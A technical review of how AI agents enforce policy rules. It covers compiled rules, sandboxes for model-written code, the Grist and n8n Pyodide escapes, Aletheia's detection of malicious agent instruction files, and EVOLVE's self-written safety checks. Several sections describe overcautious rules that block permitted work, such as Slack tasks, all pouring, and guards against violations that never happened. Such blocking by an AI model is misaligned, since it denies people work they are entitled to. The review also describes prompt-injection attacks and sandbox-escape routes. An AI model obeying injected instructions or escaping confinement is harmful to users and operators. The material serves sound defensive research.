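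Many of the remaining violations come from missing rules. The compiler proposed rules for only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Of the 40 retail violations that got through, 21 broke one of two clauses that the compiler had never turned into a rule, one on where a refund may go and the other on exchanging an item for itself. A missing rule raises no error, so a company has to compare its policy with the rules to find what was left out.

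Alternatively, a model can read the conversation before every change. Yu and colleagues built a version of this for the airline and found no significant difference in task success. It made 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations and took 74% longer. The stored rules run in microseconds without a model.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks when the rules were enforced. The benchmark has no policies, so the researchers had to write their own. Their main rule lets an agent write only to people, channels and addresses that the user has named or, for payments, that appear in the transaction history. On tasks with no attack, success fell by 5.0 percentage points for travel, 8.3 for banking, 22.5 for office work and 76.2 for Slack, the workplace chat program. The first two drops could be due to chance. On Slack, the agent went from completing 90.5% of its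 tasks to 14.3%.

The rule stopped every attack on Slack, where 70.5% had succeeded before. But a normal request there is to summarise an article a colleague posted and send it to the team, which requires the agent to act on a link it found while reading messages. Attacks make the agent do the same thing, so the rule blocks both. That is acceptable for payments, where the customer usually names the payee, but not for an assistant whose job is to act on its messages.

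### Rules written by o1 and GPT-5

Two other groups have tested safety rules written by older models. In *AGENTSPEC*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) designed a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, a rule might stop a household robot from pouring liquid onto anything that should stay dry. They first wrote rules by hand, then asked OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, to write them, including the Python code for each check.

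The paper reports that o1's rules for the robot had a precision (the share of alarms that are justified) of 95.56% and a recall (the share of real hazards that the rules catch) of 70.96%. But it also gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases the rules stopped, which would be recall. The two labels appear to be swapped. There were 225 risky scenarios that o1 had not seen, and 215 of 225 is 95.56%. If the rules also stopped 88 safe tasks, precision would be 215 out of 303, or 70.96%. In that case, the rules missed few hazards, but about three in ten of their alarms were false.

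The generated rules can be too strict or too loose. o1 turned a vague instruction not to pour liquids in ways that cause harm into a ban on all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. Another rule did not classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. For agents that run code, the rules stopped 87.26% of risky cases but often protected only the files named in the examples. For self-driving cars, the rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. One rule for fog and rain limited the car's speed only in the fast lane.

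People make these errors too. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested expert-written rules for the same framework on recorded agent sessions. For code, the rules caught 97% of unsafe sessions, but only 54% of their alarms were justified. For household robots, every alarm was justified, but they caught only 33% of unsafe sessions.

Their own program starts from the expert rules, replays them over sessions that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and edits the rules that got a session wrong. For example, if a rule against deleting files blocks harmless clean-ups, the program can add an exception for temporary files. After these edits, precision for code rose to 96% and recall to 100%. For robots, recall rose to 94%, while precision fell slightly to 93%. The robot score seems to cover all 52 unsafe sessions in the data, including those the program learned from, so it is probably too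 high.

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) asked GPT-5 to write rules for detecting incidents after they happen, and used the rules without manual correction. The rules detected 471 of 557 incidents (84.6%) among agents that run code, 143 of 149 (96.0%) among household robots and 39 of 44 (88.6%) among agents that use a web browser. These results are close to o1's, but the tests are too different to show whether GPT-5 writes better rules. An AIR check is an ordinary sentence, such as "a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory", and the agent's own model decides each time whether it is true. That takes 7 to 12 seconds, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for a check in AgentSpec. AIR's rules cannot run without a model, so they are not executable rules in the sense used here.

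GPT-5 also wrote rules that were too narrow or too broad. One mentioned only a metal fork in a microwave and missed other dangerous objects, while another warned vaguely that a microwave may cause a fire. Some repair steps were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file. The results for GPT-5's rules don't include a false alarm rate, although Xiao and colleagues say the vague rules increase false alarms. They conclude that people need to validate and correct such rules.

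### Whether a rule means what the policy means

The basic economy rule is wrong, although it passed all of NOMOS's structural checks. Another clause of the airline's policy lets customers change cabin on a basic economy ticket if they keep the same flights, but the rule blocks every use of the tool that makes the change. Four of 15 sampled refusals under this rule blocked a change that the policy allows. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used to measure violations contain the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it. Yu and colleagues found the mistake after a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reviewed the refusals against the full policy.

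A rule can also be weaker than the policy clause it enforces. One AgentDojo policy allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the user had asked for an event with that title and those participants. The compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change, so when a user asked the agent to send an email, the rule allowed an attacker's calendar event.

In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) measured how well structural checks catch errors of this kind. Their rules about who may see or change what came from documents such as the requirements for a health-record system. They used 120 rules with a deliberate error, each granting access to something broader than the policy sentence allowed, such as a patient's whole record instead of an identification number. Structural tests from an earlier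 system caught 11 of them (9.2%) and missed the rest because a rule that grants too much is still well formed.

Their remedy is back-translation. Software turns each rule back into an English sentence, and a separate model call compares it with the original. On their own system's output for 714 policy sentences, this comparison and a few simple checks flagged 10.5% of the sentences, about 75, for a person to read. Those included 26 of the 31 sentences the system had got wrong. A reviewer would have much less to read, but the other five errors would have gone into force unflagged.

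*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a narrower check that looks for particular words. If the policy says "their own records" and the rule has no condition on ownership, software sends the rule back to the model.

 

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) check rules drawn from Texas statutes. A model turns each rule back into English and then turns that English into a second rule, and a formal tool checks whether the two rules are logically equivalent. If they are, that is evidence that the first rule is faithful to the statute, but a wrong rule could also pass if the model misread a sentence the same way twice.

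Mathematical proof does not guarantee that enforced rules match the written policy either. In *RAISE* (2026), a solver proves that an access policy satisfies a set of formal checks, but a model generated those checks from the written requirement. The researchers review a sample to assess whether the checks match the requirement. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives formal guarantees that its system enforces a policy correctly, under the stated assumption that the policy faithfully represents what the user intended.

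Sometimes the policy's wording is unclear. The airline's policy requires the agent to list the details of an action and get an explicit yes before changing the database. If a customer agrees to three changes at once, that yes could cover all three or only the first. Yu and colleagues chose the stricter reading. Under the looser one, the agent's violation rate without rules is 36.8% instead of 66.3%, and with rules it is still 2.6%. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 calls, it disagreed with their hand-written rules on about half. Of the 77 disagreements over clauses that those rules cover, 24 were about this question. Back-translation cannot settle the question because both readings fit the sentence, so someone at the airline has to say which one it meant.

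## What a sandboxed rule executor blocks, and what it lets through

A rule can match the written policy and still contain code that opens the wrong file or never finishes. A sandbox is meant to stop such code, which is more likely to run when a model writes the rules and nobody reads them. The model may make a mistake, or it may follow instructions that an attacker hid in a document (prompt injection). In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can reliably resist prompt injection while they depend on current language models. They recommend designing the surrounding system so that an attacker's text cannot trigger a harmful action even if it fools the model.

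Developers can confine a generated rule in at least four ways. These methods differ in which part of the system enforces the limit and how much the rule can still do.

### A small language with nothing dangerous in it

The narrowest option is to have the model write in a language that has no operation for opening a file or a network connection. In the system built by Yu and colleagues, for example, the model can only combine conditions and tools from fixed lists.

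Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, designed such a language for an experiment with video games. Language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read the source code of a small game and wrote a player for it, which then ran without the model. In one version, the player had to be a neural network written in this language. The language only does arithmetic on grids of numbers, such as adding two grids or finding the largest value in each row. Every loop repeats a fixed number of times, at most 256, and cannot contain another loop. A program can have up to 1,000 steps and execute at most 10,000 per move, counting each repetition of a loop, so software can calculate the maximum amount of computation before anything runs.

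The interpreter enforces these limits because it can only carry out operations that the language defines. It needs no list of forbidden functions.

The small language's narrowness lowers success rates. On game levels the models had not seen, the four strongest models' ordinary Python players succeeded 97–100% of the time. Programs in a cut-down form of Python with similar limits on loops and size succeeded 91% of the time, and the networks in the small language succeeded 79% of the time. Playing a game is harder to express than most business rules, though, and a rule such as "three or more chargebacks" can be written in almost any language.

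Two risks remain apart from a wrong verdict. The first is a bug in the code behind an operation, which runs with whatever access its author gave it. Such a bug affects every rule that uses the operation. The second comes from regular expressions, the usual notation for text patterns such as "three digits, then a dash". A regular expression cannot open a file, but some matching programs take an extremely long time on certain inputs, so matching needs a time limit too.

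A company also has to make sure it is using the narrow language. The workflow program Orcheo has a restricted mode, in which a saved workflow can only declare its steps. It also has an unrestricted mode, which runs any code the workflow's author writes. That code runs inside the main program, and customers are not separated from one another. If nobody chooses a mode, Orcheo runs in the unrestricted one and logs a warning. Its documentation recommends that mode only for local or self-hosted development, and its installer now selects the restricted mode for some kinds of server.

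### Python with a list of permitted imports

Mahesh's startup rules and o1's safety checks were both written in Python, an ordinary programming language that can read files, start other programs and connect to the internet. Running such code safely requires a sandbox that removes those abilities.

Lehmann did this for the code that the models wrote. Before any code runs, a checker reads its syntax tree, a structured outline of the program, and rejects it if it imports anything outside a list of 24 modules. Most of these handle mathematics, text or data structures. A second check looks at imports again while the code is running. The checker also rejects certain names:

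- `open`, which opens files, and the functions in the NumPy mathematics library that read and write files, which would otherwise be a way around the ban.
- `exec` and `eval`, which run a piece of text as code.
- Names for starting other programs or calling code written in other languages.
- Every name that begins with a double underscore. Python uses such names to link objects to the interpreter's internals, and code could follow those links to a forbidden function.

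Code that passes runs in a separate process that starts in an empty folder. Lehmann also clears the environment variables, which are settings a program inherits from the system and often include passwords. Each game gets a new process, so nothing the player stores in memory carries over to the next game. A business could likewise start a new process for each customer. The player has 10 seconds for each move and 600 seconds of processor time for the whole game, and a crash or timeout counts as an invalid move.

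The checker flags some features without rejecting them. Of 3,719 finished networks, 210 came from code with at least one such flag, and 193 of those flags were for a `while` loop, which can run forever if its condition never changes. The time limit makes it reasonable to allow these loops.

Lehmann also tested a version in which the prompt told the models not to simulate future moves, but no software blocked it. Of 138 players, 56 contained a kind of code that could be used for this. The prompt allowed some uses of that code, so it isn't clear how many of the 56 broke the rule. That uncertainty is a good reason to enforce limits in software where possible.

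Lehmann designed the sandbox for a writer who is not hostile but might accidentally read data or copy a table of answers into the code. That assumption is fair for an experiment with games but weaker for a company whose model reads customers' emails before it writes rules, because an attacker who can steer the model needs only one way around the list of forbidden names. Python offers many, as the flaws in n8n's sandbox described below show.

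### A container without network access or credentials

A container gives a program its own files and a restricted view of the machine. The operating system enforces the limits from outside the program, whatever language the code uses, so nobody has to list every dangerous function in advance.

*LLMs Writing Code?* (Rempe, 2025), a post for the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, lists sensible container settings for code that a model writes. The container should block outgoing connections by default, let the code write files only where it must, limit memory and processor use, and stop the code after, for example, 30 seconds.

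A container does not protect data that its operator puts inside it. If someone copies a database password into the container, for example, the rule can read it. Without network access, the rule cannot use the password directly, but it could include the password in its output.

Many real containers need some network access. The software development platform GitLab runs AI agents in a container, and by default its sandbox allows connections only to the machine itself, the customer's GitLab site and the service that runs the agents. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if a customer's own container lacks the sandboxing program or that program cannot start, the agent runs anyway, with no network restrictions. The sandbox therefore fails open, in the sense used for the Google outage, and the customer may not notice because the agent works normally.

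Containers on one machine normally share its kernel, so a kernel flaw could let code escape. Google's gVisor reduces this risk by handling most of the code's kernel requests in place of the machine's kernel. In the forum thread *What is best suited as sandbox, between GVisor and Pyodide?*, a developer of the spreadsheet program Grist describes two drawbacks. Starting the sandboxed program in gVisor is slow, so Grist starts it once, saves a snapshot and launches copies of that. Running gVisor inside Docker, the most common container system, requires a patch that weakens part of its protection.

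### A read-only database connection

Many business rules are questions about a database, such as which addresses have three or more chargebacks. A model can write such a rule in SQL, the standard language for database queries. *SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, 2026) describes an open-source service that turns a user's question into SQL and runs it on a live PostgreSQL database. Each query answers one question, but the service's protection would also suit a stored rule.

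The service sets the database connection to read-only immediately after connecting, so the database rejects any command to add, change or delete data, including any the model writes. The service also returns at most 50 rows.

In PostgreSQL, a session can turn off its own read-only setting, so the setting is not quite the hard boundary Ijaz calls it. A safer design also uses a database account without write permission.

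The query can still read anything the account can read, including other customers' records if they are in the same tables. The 50-row cap limits how much the query returns, but not how much the database reads to produce it. A query that compares every order with every other order could occupy the server for hours and return one row. Ijaz suggests adding a timeout.

Read-only access does not stop a query from returning a wrong answer, and wrong answers are common. Ijaz tested five open-weight models on 437 questions from BIRD, a benchmark built on large, untidy databases, and the best of them answered 49.0% correctly. Ijaz also cites a better system that reaches about 73% on BIRD. The service accepts a query as soon as it runs without an error and returns at least one row. Ijaz chose this rule because a model that rechecks a correct query sometimes changes it into a wrong one. As a result,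 a query that counts the wrong rows usually passes on the first attempt.

### The four designs compared

| Threat | Small language | Restricted Python | Container without network or credentials | Read-only database connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network connections | Impossible | Blocked unless the code gets around the lists | Blocked by the operating system | Blocked unless the database has functions that connect elsewhere |
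| Files | Impossible | Blocked unless the code gets around the lists | Only the container's own files | Depends on the account's permissions |
| Credentials | Out of reach | Out of reach if the environment is clean and the lists hold | None to find, if the operator left them out | Readable if a table contains them |
| Other customers' data | Only what the executor passes in | Only what the executor passes in, if the lists hold | Safe if each customer has a separate container | Readable unless the account's permissions exclude it |
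| Endless loops | Impossible if loops have a fixed length, but text patterns need a time limit | Stopped by a time limit | Stopped by a time limit | Need a query timeout |

A company can combine these designs, for instance by running restricted Python inside a container, so that both layers must fail before the code reaches anything valuable. The next two cases show why a second layer is useful.

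### Grist and n8n

Around the end of 2025, security researchers disclosed that code could escape the sandboxes of Grist and n8n. Grist is a spreadsheet program whose formulas are written in Python, and n8n automates work by letting users connect services such as email and databases and add their own code. Both save code that a user wrote and run it later on a server, so their sandboxes do the same job as one for model-written rules, although the reports don't involve a model.

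Both flaws concerned Pyodide, a version of Python that can run inside a web browser. A browser prevents a web page, and any Python running in it, from reading the visitor's files or starting programs. Grist and n8n ran Pyodide on a server, without a browser. Pyodide's Python can communicate with the JavaScript that hosts it, and JavaScript on a server can usually read files and start programs. Python code that reached the host JavaScript could therefore control the server.

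Grist's flaw is listed in a public catalogue as CVE-2026-24002, with a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. According to CVE's *pyodide sandbox option is insecure* (2026), published on 22 January, it affected versions before 1.7.9 in which the operator had chosen the Pyodide option. If someone opened a malicious spreadsheet on such a server, the spreadsheet could run any program there. According to the record, Pyodide in this setting "does not have a useful sandbox barrier".

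Grist-Core 1.7.9 runs Pyodide under Deno, a program for running JavaScript that blocks access to files, the network and other programs unless the operator grants it. Operators could also switch to the gVisor option. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pyodide Sandbox Escape Enables Remote Code Execution in Grist-Core* credits Cyera Research Labs with discovering the escape, and advises operators to treat formulas as a privileged capability rather than ordinary spreadsheet content. It also lists Grist users in the French public sector and more than 1,000 higher-education organisations, but this covers all Grist users, not only those who had chosen Pyodide.

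The Grist developer had already called Pyodide's security "a bit of a question mark" in the forum thread on gVisor, because Pyodide's makers did not intend it for confining code on a server. Grist still offered Pyodide because it was easier to install.

n8n's flaw, CVE-2025-68668, scored 9.9. CVE's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* (2025), published on 26 December, covers every version from 1.0.0 up to 2.0.0, which fixed it. Anyone with an account that could create or edit workflows could run commands on the server with the same privileges as n8n itself. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no known exploitation of either flaw on the day its record appeared.

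n8n fixed the flaw by replacing Pyodide with a "task runner", a separate process that runs ordinary Python code. According to GitHub's advisory of the same name (2025), n8n introduced the task runner as an option in version 1.111.0 and made it the default in version 2.0.0. Customers who could not upgrade could turn on the task runner themselves, or disable Python or the code feature.

The new sandbox had flaws as well, and n8n disclosed at least four more by mid-June 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026), from January, describes an escape using ordinary Python features and also scores it 9.9. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* describes a flaw in which the sandbox did not sufficiently restrict some of Python's built-in objects. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) covers another escape, and GitLab's *GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp* (2026) covers a way past the program that checks the code's syntax tree before the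 code runs. Lehmann's sandbox uses the same type of check.

The damage from the January escape depended mostly on where n8n's task runner ran. In "internal" mode, n8n starts the runner as a process on its own machine, and the escape could give an attacker the whole n8n installation. In "external" mode, the runner is in a separate container, so the attacker's code stayed there and couldn't reach n8n's main server, though it might still interfere with other tasks on the same runner.

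n8n warns in *Set up task runners* that in internal mode, anyone who can edit a workflow could read the database, the encryption key and the stored credentials. It tells customers to use external mode in production. Like Orcheo, n8n still defaults to the less secure mode, though it has deprecated internal mode and plans to remove it.

A model that writes stored rules has the same power as an n8n user who can edit workflows. The n8n attacker needed an account, but someone who hides instructions in a document the model reads may not need one. A GitLab advisory describes the same type of flaw in mcp-run-python, a tool for AI models that runs Python code through Pyodide. It warns that code from "a user or an AI model" could reach the surrounding JavaScript and then secretly replace other tools on the same server, such as one for reading files, while the server seemed to work normally.

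### The shop's rule in a perfect sandbox

The online shop's rule for cancelling orders would do the same damage inside a sandbox with no flaws, because all four sandbox designs would let it return "cancel" for the wrong customers. In a small language, the rule only counts and compares. In Python it needs no imports, in a container it never tries to use the network, and as a database query it only reads data.

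A sandbox limits what a rule's code can access, but not what other software does with the rule's verdict. That software usually has the permissions the sandbox denied to the rule, since otherwise the verdict would have no effect.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that has to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounting department. If one model reads all the files, instructions in a malicious file could lead it to send private documents to an attacker. They limit the harm by having a separate model, with no tools, read each file and answer only yes or no to whether it is one of the invoices. The worst a malicious file can then do is get marked as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by supplying a real invoice.

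This trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong "yes" only sends the accounting department one extra attachment. If a "yes" made the company pay the invoice automatically, the same mistake would cost money, even though the model would be just as confined.

A rule executor should accept only verdicts from a short list, such as "allow", "hold" and "cancel". A rule that can return any text could include a customer's address or a password, and the next program might display the text or send it on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn about outputs that leak data through embedded links. Lehmann's executor makes a similar check by rejecting any network whose parts have the wrong names or sizes. These checks cover only the form of the output, so an executor would accept "cancel" even if the customer had not committed fraud.

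Rules about human approval can have the same gap if they cover only the code. Rempe advises companies to have a person approve model-written code that modifies data, calls outside services or could be destructive. The shop's rule modifies no data and calls no outside services, so the first two tests would not flag it if applied to the code alone. A reviewer would recognize it as destructive only if they knew that the order system acts on the word "cancel". The tests work better if the company applies them to both the code and the action its output triggers.

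The shop could also set a daily limit on cancellations in the order system. The rule cancels 250 orders a day, of which 200 are mistakes. If the shop normally cancelled about 50 a day, it could have the order system stop cancelling at 100 and alert someone. At the same error rate, about 80 customers would lose their orders before the cancellations stopped, instead of 1,200 over six days. Nobody would need to know in advance what was wrong with the rule. The limit would not help with a rule that makes a few mistakes a day, and a real wave of fraud would also trigger it.

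### Using a sandbox to find malicious instructions

Sandboxes can test instructions as well as confine code. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs the same task with and without certain permissions to detect instructions that request access the task does not need.

Programmers keep instruction files for AI coding agents, such as AGENTS.md, in their software projects. They often call these files rules, but, like the rules in AIR, the files are not executable because a model has to interpret them. Like a stored rule, though, such a file affects every later session. An attacker who can add a line to it might tell the agent to upload project files to an outside server before finishing its work. The agent could do that and still complete the programmer's task correctly, so checking the finished program would not reveal the upload.

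Aletheia works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the file into a list of permissions, each with an action and a target. An instruction to upload an archive becomes three permissions: to read the archive, to run the transfer program and to connect to the outside server.
2. The agent does a test task in a sandbox that grants all these permissions, plus a fixed baseline that the task itself requires.
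3. The agent does the task again from the same starting point, once for each permission, with that one permission missing. The instruction file stays the same, so the agent still reads the request to upload the archive, but the sandbox blocks it.
4. The same tests check every result. If the task succeeds both with all permissions and without one of them, that permission was unnecessary, and Aletheia flags the file.

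A file that asks for *n* permissions therefore takes *n* + 1 runs, or four in the upload example. More exactly, a permission *p* is unnecessary for the task if

the task passes with all permissions, and passes without *p*, and the sandbox without *p* allows strictly less than the full one.

The last condition covers overlapping permissions. If a file's requested permissions include reading both a document and the folder that contains it, removing the document permission changes nothing, because the folder permission still covers the document. A success in that run would be meaningless. Someone other than the file's author must also supply the tests and the baseline. Otherwise an attacker could define the upload as part of the task.

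The method can only identify permissions that are unnecessary when removed one at a time. If a file requests two editing programs and either would do, the task succeeds when one is removed but might fail when both are. A failure also doesn't show that the missing permission was needed, since the agent may have failed for some other reason.

Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on 314 files with malicious instructions, all from a benchmark of attacks on coding agents, and 85 harmless files, 80 of which came from real projects. Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files and 3 of the harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 3.5%. On the harmless files, it took an average of 44.35 seconds and cost about $0.22 per file.

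With only 85 harmless files, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Even a 3.5% rate would matter if malicious files are rare. If 100 of 10,000 files were malicious and Aletheia caught them all, it would also flag about 350 harmless files, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. It would still be useful, because a person would have about 450 files to read instead of 10,000.

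The test task raises a larger doubt. Every run gave the agent, GPT-5.5, the same task of renaming a function in a small Python program, which requires almost nothing that a project's instructions might ask for. For example, a file on how to publish a new version of the program may legitimately request network access, but the renaming task would succeed without it. Shi and colleagues accept that their false alarms show the need for tasks that match each file's purpose. The low false-alarm rate probably also depends on the baseline, which can already include the usual development tools, so a harmless request to use them does not count as extra access.

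The malicious files also suit the method, because attacks that read credentials or send data elsewhere need extra permissions. An instruction to write subtly insecure code into a file the agent is already editing needs none, so Aletheia would miss it unless the tests checked for that weakness. Running the task with fewer permissions would not reveal the shop's mistake either, because the rule for cancelling orders requests only the permission it needs, which is to read the table of chargebacks and refunds.

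## Safety checks that an agent system writes for itself

Every rule in NOMOS starts from a policy that people wrote, but the EVOLVE system has no such policy. Its language models decide what is dangerous about a request, write a small program to detect the danger, and keep the program for later requests. No person approves the programs before they run. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe EVOLVE in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*. They built it to protect AI agents that manage files, move money or control devices.

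Each program, or check, is a Python function. It receives the text of the user's request and of the action the agent plans to take, and returns "True" if it detects a risk and "False" if not. A check is therefore an executable rule, and the library where EVOLVE keeps its checks is a rule store. A language model receives the check's result and decides whether to allow the action, whereas the shop's rule for cancelling orders decides the case alone.

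### The path of one check

In one test, a user asked an agent to send five dollars to an outside address saved in a notepad. EVOLVE handles a request like this in five steps:

1. Analysis: a model reads the request, the planned action and a list of known risks. It names the risk, adding a new category if none fits, and decides whether the case needs a check. If so, it writes one.
2. Reuse: software picks out the stored checks for the same kind of risk, and a model looks for one that does a similar job. If there is one, a model merges the two into a broader check.
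3. Execution: EVOLVE runs the check in a Docker container, which keeps side effects away from real systems, and records the input and output.
4. Audit: a model looks for ten kinds of security flaw from a public catalogue, such as letting an attacker's text run as a command. If it finds one, it rewrites the check and audits it again, up to three times. EVOLVE discards a check that still fails.
5. Deployment: a model makes the final decision about the agent's action, and the check joins the library.

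The run in the container gives only limited evidence about a check. EVOLVE runs the check only on the request that prompted it, so the execution record doesn't cover the harmless requests the check will handle later. In the published pseudocode, EVOLVE doesn't run a check again after rewriting it, and the auditor only reads the new code. Yang and colleagues write that the auditor reviews the execution record, but their published audit prompt has places for the request, the action and the code, but not for the record. It is therefore unclear how much the run contributes to the audit.

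### A sandbox that a model imitates

A container can run the check, but it often can't run the agent's action because it doesn't include systems such as the user's bank or front-door lock. EVOLVE therefore has a second sandbox, in which a language model reads a description of the environment and predicts what the action would do. The model also simulates the check by reading its Python code and reporting whether it would return "True".

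A model's prediction of what an agent's action will do is better than no evidence. A prediction that a transfer would go to an unknown account, for example, is a reason to stop and check. A prediction that nothing will go wrong is weaker evidence, because the model can only foresee problems it already knows about. Sometimes there is only the user's instruction and no list of planned actions, so another model guesses the actions first, and the prediction then depends on that guess.

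Having a language model imitate a check's code has little advantage over running the code. Running a function that matches text takes almost no time and shows what the function does, whereas a model may report what it was meant to do. For example, one published check, meant to stop attackers from running commands, raises an alarm if the action opens a .log file with an ordinary file-reading command and the request contains the word "check" or "analyze". It therefore treats a request to check a server's log for errors as an attack. Python would return "True" every time, but a model imitating the code might reason that reading a log is harmless and answer "False", which would hide the false alarm.

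The imitating model also reads the user's request, so an attacker could write a request that misleads it. Yang and colleagues make the container the default, and they don't report how often the two sandboxes agree.

### Flaws in the checks, and what the audit removed

The prompt for writing a check warns the model about the ten security flaws. On average, more than 20% of the checks that DeepSeek and GPT-4o wrote still contained at least one, and 50% of GPT-4o's checks for smart devices did. The audit reduced the share of flawed checks from 44.78% to 8.20% for DeepSeek's programming checks and from 15.89% to 1.87% for GPT-4o's finance checks.

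A language model counted those flaws, so Yang and colleagues also asked four security researchers who had not helped to build EVOLVE to inspect 720 checks. Half came from before the audit and half from after it, and the researchers did not see the model's answers. These are the totals for the three benchmarks:

| | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Checks inspected | 360 | 360 |
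| Flawed, according to the researchers | 86 (24%) | 26 (7%) |
| Flawed checks that the model also flagged | 74 | 20 |
| Flawed checks that the model missed | 12 | 6 |
| Sound checks that the model flagged | 15 | 5 |

Some of the checks were flawed, and the audit removed most of the flaws. The model and the researchers agreed on 91% to 98% of checks, but high agreement is easy to reach when most checks are sound. After the audit, calling every check sound would have matched the researchers 93% of the time. The share of flawed checks that the model missed is more informative, and it rose from 14% before the audit to 23% after it.

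The model still flagged 25 of the audited checks, although only checks that pass are supposed to enter the library. About 2% of the checks EVOLVE kept were flawed if it discarded those 25, and 7% if it kept them.

The researchers and the model looked for the same ten flaws, so neither count includes any others. Most of the ten concern what an attacker could do with the code, and several would be harmless in a sandbox without files or a network connection.

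The auditor can also be wrong. One published check covers emails containing genetic or medical data. According to the paper, the first version wrote sensitive information to a log, but the code as published does not write to a log. The repaired version still accepts a word such as "secure" in the planned action as a sign that the email is protected, so an email could pass just because its subject line contains that word.

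### Effects on harmful and harmless requests

Yang and colleagues tested EVOLVE with four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) on three benchmarks of requests and agent actions labelled safe or unsafe. In all 12 combinations, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.87 and 0.92, higher than those of four earlier systems. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks, it missed 15% to 18% of the harmful ones.

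The paper doesn't report the share of harmless requests that EVOLVE blocked, but its other figures imply that it was between 9% and 12% for DeepSeek on the R-Judge benchmark.

A separate test shows what the stored checks contribute. Yang and colleagues froze the library and gave it to GPT-4o, which then judged 252 R-Judge records with and without it. The reported scores work out to these counts:

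| | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with stored checks |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe records flagged, of 155 | 152 | 153 |
| Harmless records flagged, of 97 | 91 | 53 |

The checks clearly helped, but mainly because GPT-4o alone had flagged nearly everything. With the checks, it still flagged more than half of the harmless records. Results on new requests may be worse, because EVOLVE built the library while working through the same 252 records.

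The frozen library was 78% accurate, compared with about 94% for the full system on the same kind of record, so much of EVOLVE's accuracy seems to come from the work its models do on each request. The library also doesn't reduce model calls. GPT-4o needed 3.24 calls per record with the checks and one without them, whereas the compiled programs described earlier needed none.

The ablations, tests with one part of the system removed, support the same conclusion. When Yang and colleagues replaced the open-ended risk analysis with a fixed list of risks, precision on R-Judge fell from 0.90 to 0.54 and F1 from 0.91 to 0.64. They also report that accuracy fell by only 12.6%, which is inconsistent with the precision figure, because a precision of 0.54 on a nearly balanced benchmark implies an accuracy below 60%. When the system could not reuse old checks, F1 fell only from 0.91 to 0.89.

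The paper does not test EVOLVE without the audit. Its results show that the audit removes security flaws from the checks, but not whether it improves decisions about the agent's actions. The audit could make those decisions worse if a rewrite breaks a check that worked.

### How one bad entry spreads

Reuse added only 0.02 to F1, and it lets a bad check affect more than one case. During one run of 252 records, the library grew from 21 to 84 checks, and the reuse rate rose from 55.8% to 81.9%. Merging carries code from an old check into a new one, so if a model merged the log-file check into a broader one, the false match could carry over and remain after the original was deleted.

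Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *EVOMAL* that coding agents copied bad entries from their store into new ones. With three of the six models, the contamination persisted after the originals were removed.

This can happen without an attacker. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that wrote down advice after each round of computer tasks and read it in later rounds. The agent's success rate rose until the third round and then fell, ending only 2 points above its first-round level. Deleting the entries that had caused the damage recovered only 17% of the loss, because the model had already written other entries while reading the bad ones. Stores like this usually don't record which entries the model was reading when it wrote a new one, so nobody can trace every entry that a bad one influenced.

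Those entries were written advice, and all of them could influence the next one. EVOLVE merges a new check with only one similar check, so contamination should spread more slowly there. It should also be easier to trace if the system records each merge.

A model can also write a rule against a problem that doesn't exist. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models records of a board game in which every move was legal, and asked which guards the game software needed. In some records, one square came up repeatedly, which was harmless. In 15 of 60 runs with those records, the models switched on a guard against a violation that had never happened, and one model accounted for 11 of the 15. They did this in none of the 60 runs without the pattern.

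When the models worked in a loop that could only add guards, the unnecessary guard stayed. The loop's score measured whether failures had stopped, and there had been none, so the guard could not lower the score. It did no harm in the game because the move it blocked never occurred, but an unnecessary check on a real agent's actions could block legitimate work.

### Where the surveys put the checks

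Several 2026 surveys of self-improving agents recommend checking an entry before it enters the store, as EVOLVE does, but with more kinds of check. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a scanner that combines automatic code checks, review by a model, a sandbox and a record of where the entry came from. Chen and colleagues warn that an entry's success on one task does not justify using it everywhere. They recommend keeping failures and counterexamples as well as successes, and comparing the agent's behavior on a fixed set of test cases with and without the new entry.

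That comparison is a form of replay, and it is the main thing missing from EVOLVE. Shang and colleagues included it in their own remedy, which required a new entry to have the right format, do no harm when the agent repeated a set of held-out tasks, and pass a review by a model. Entries then joined the agent's working set only if they improved results in combination, since two pieces of advice can each be harmless and still conflict. With these checks the agent improved in every round and finished 10 points above the best result without them, using a store about a fifth of the size. Removing the replay hurt results more than removing either the format check or the model review. The replays used only 14 tasks and the final test 25, so the 10-point gain is only a few tasks.

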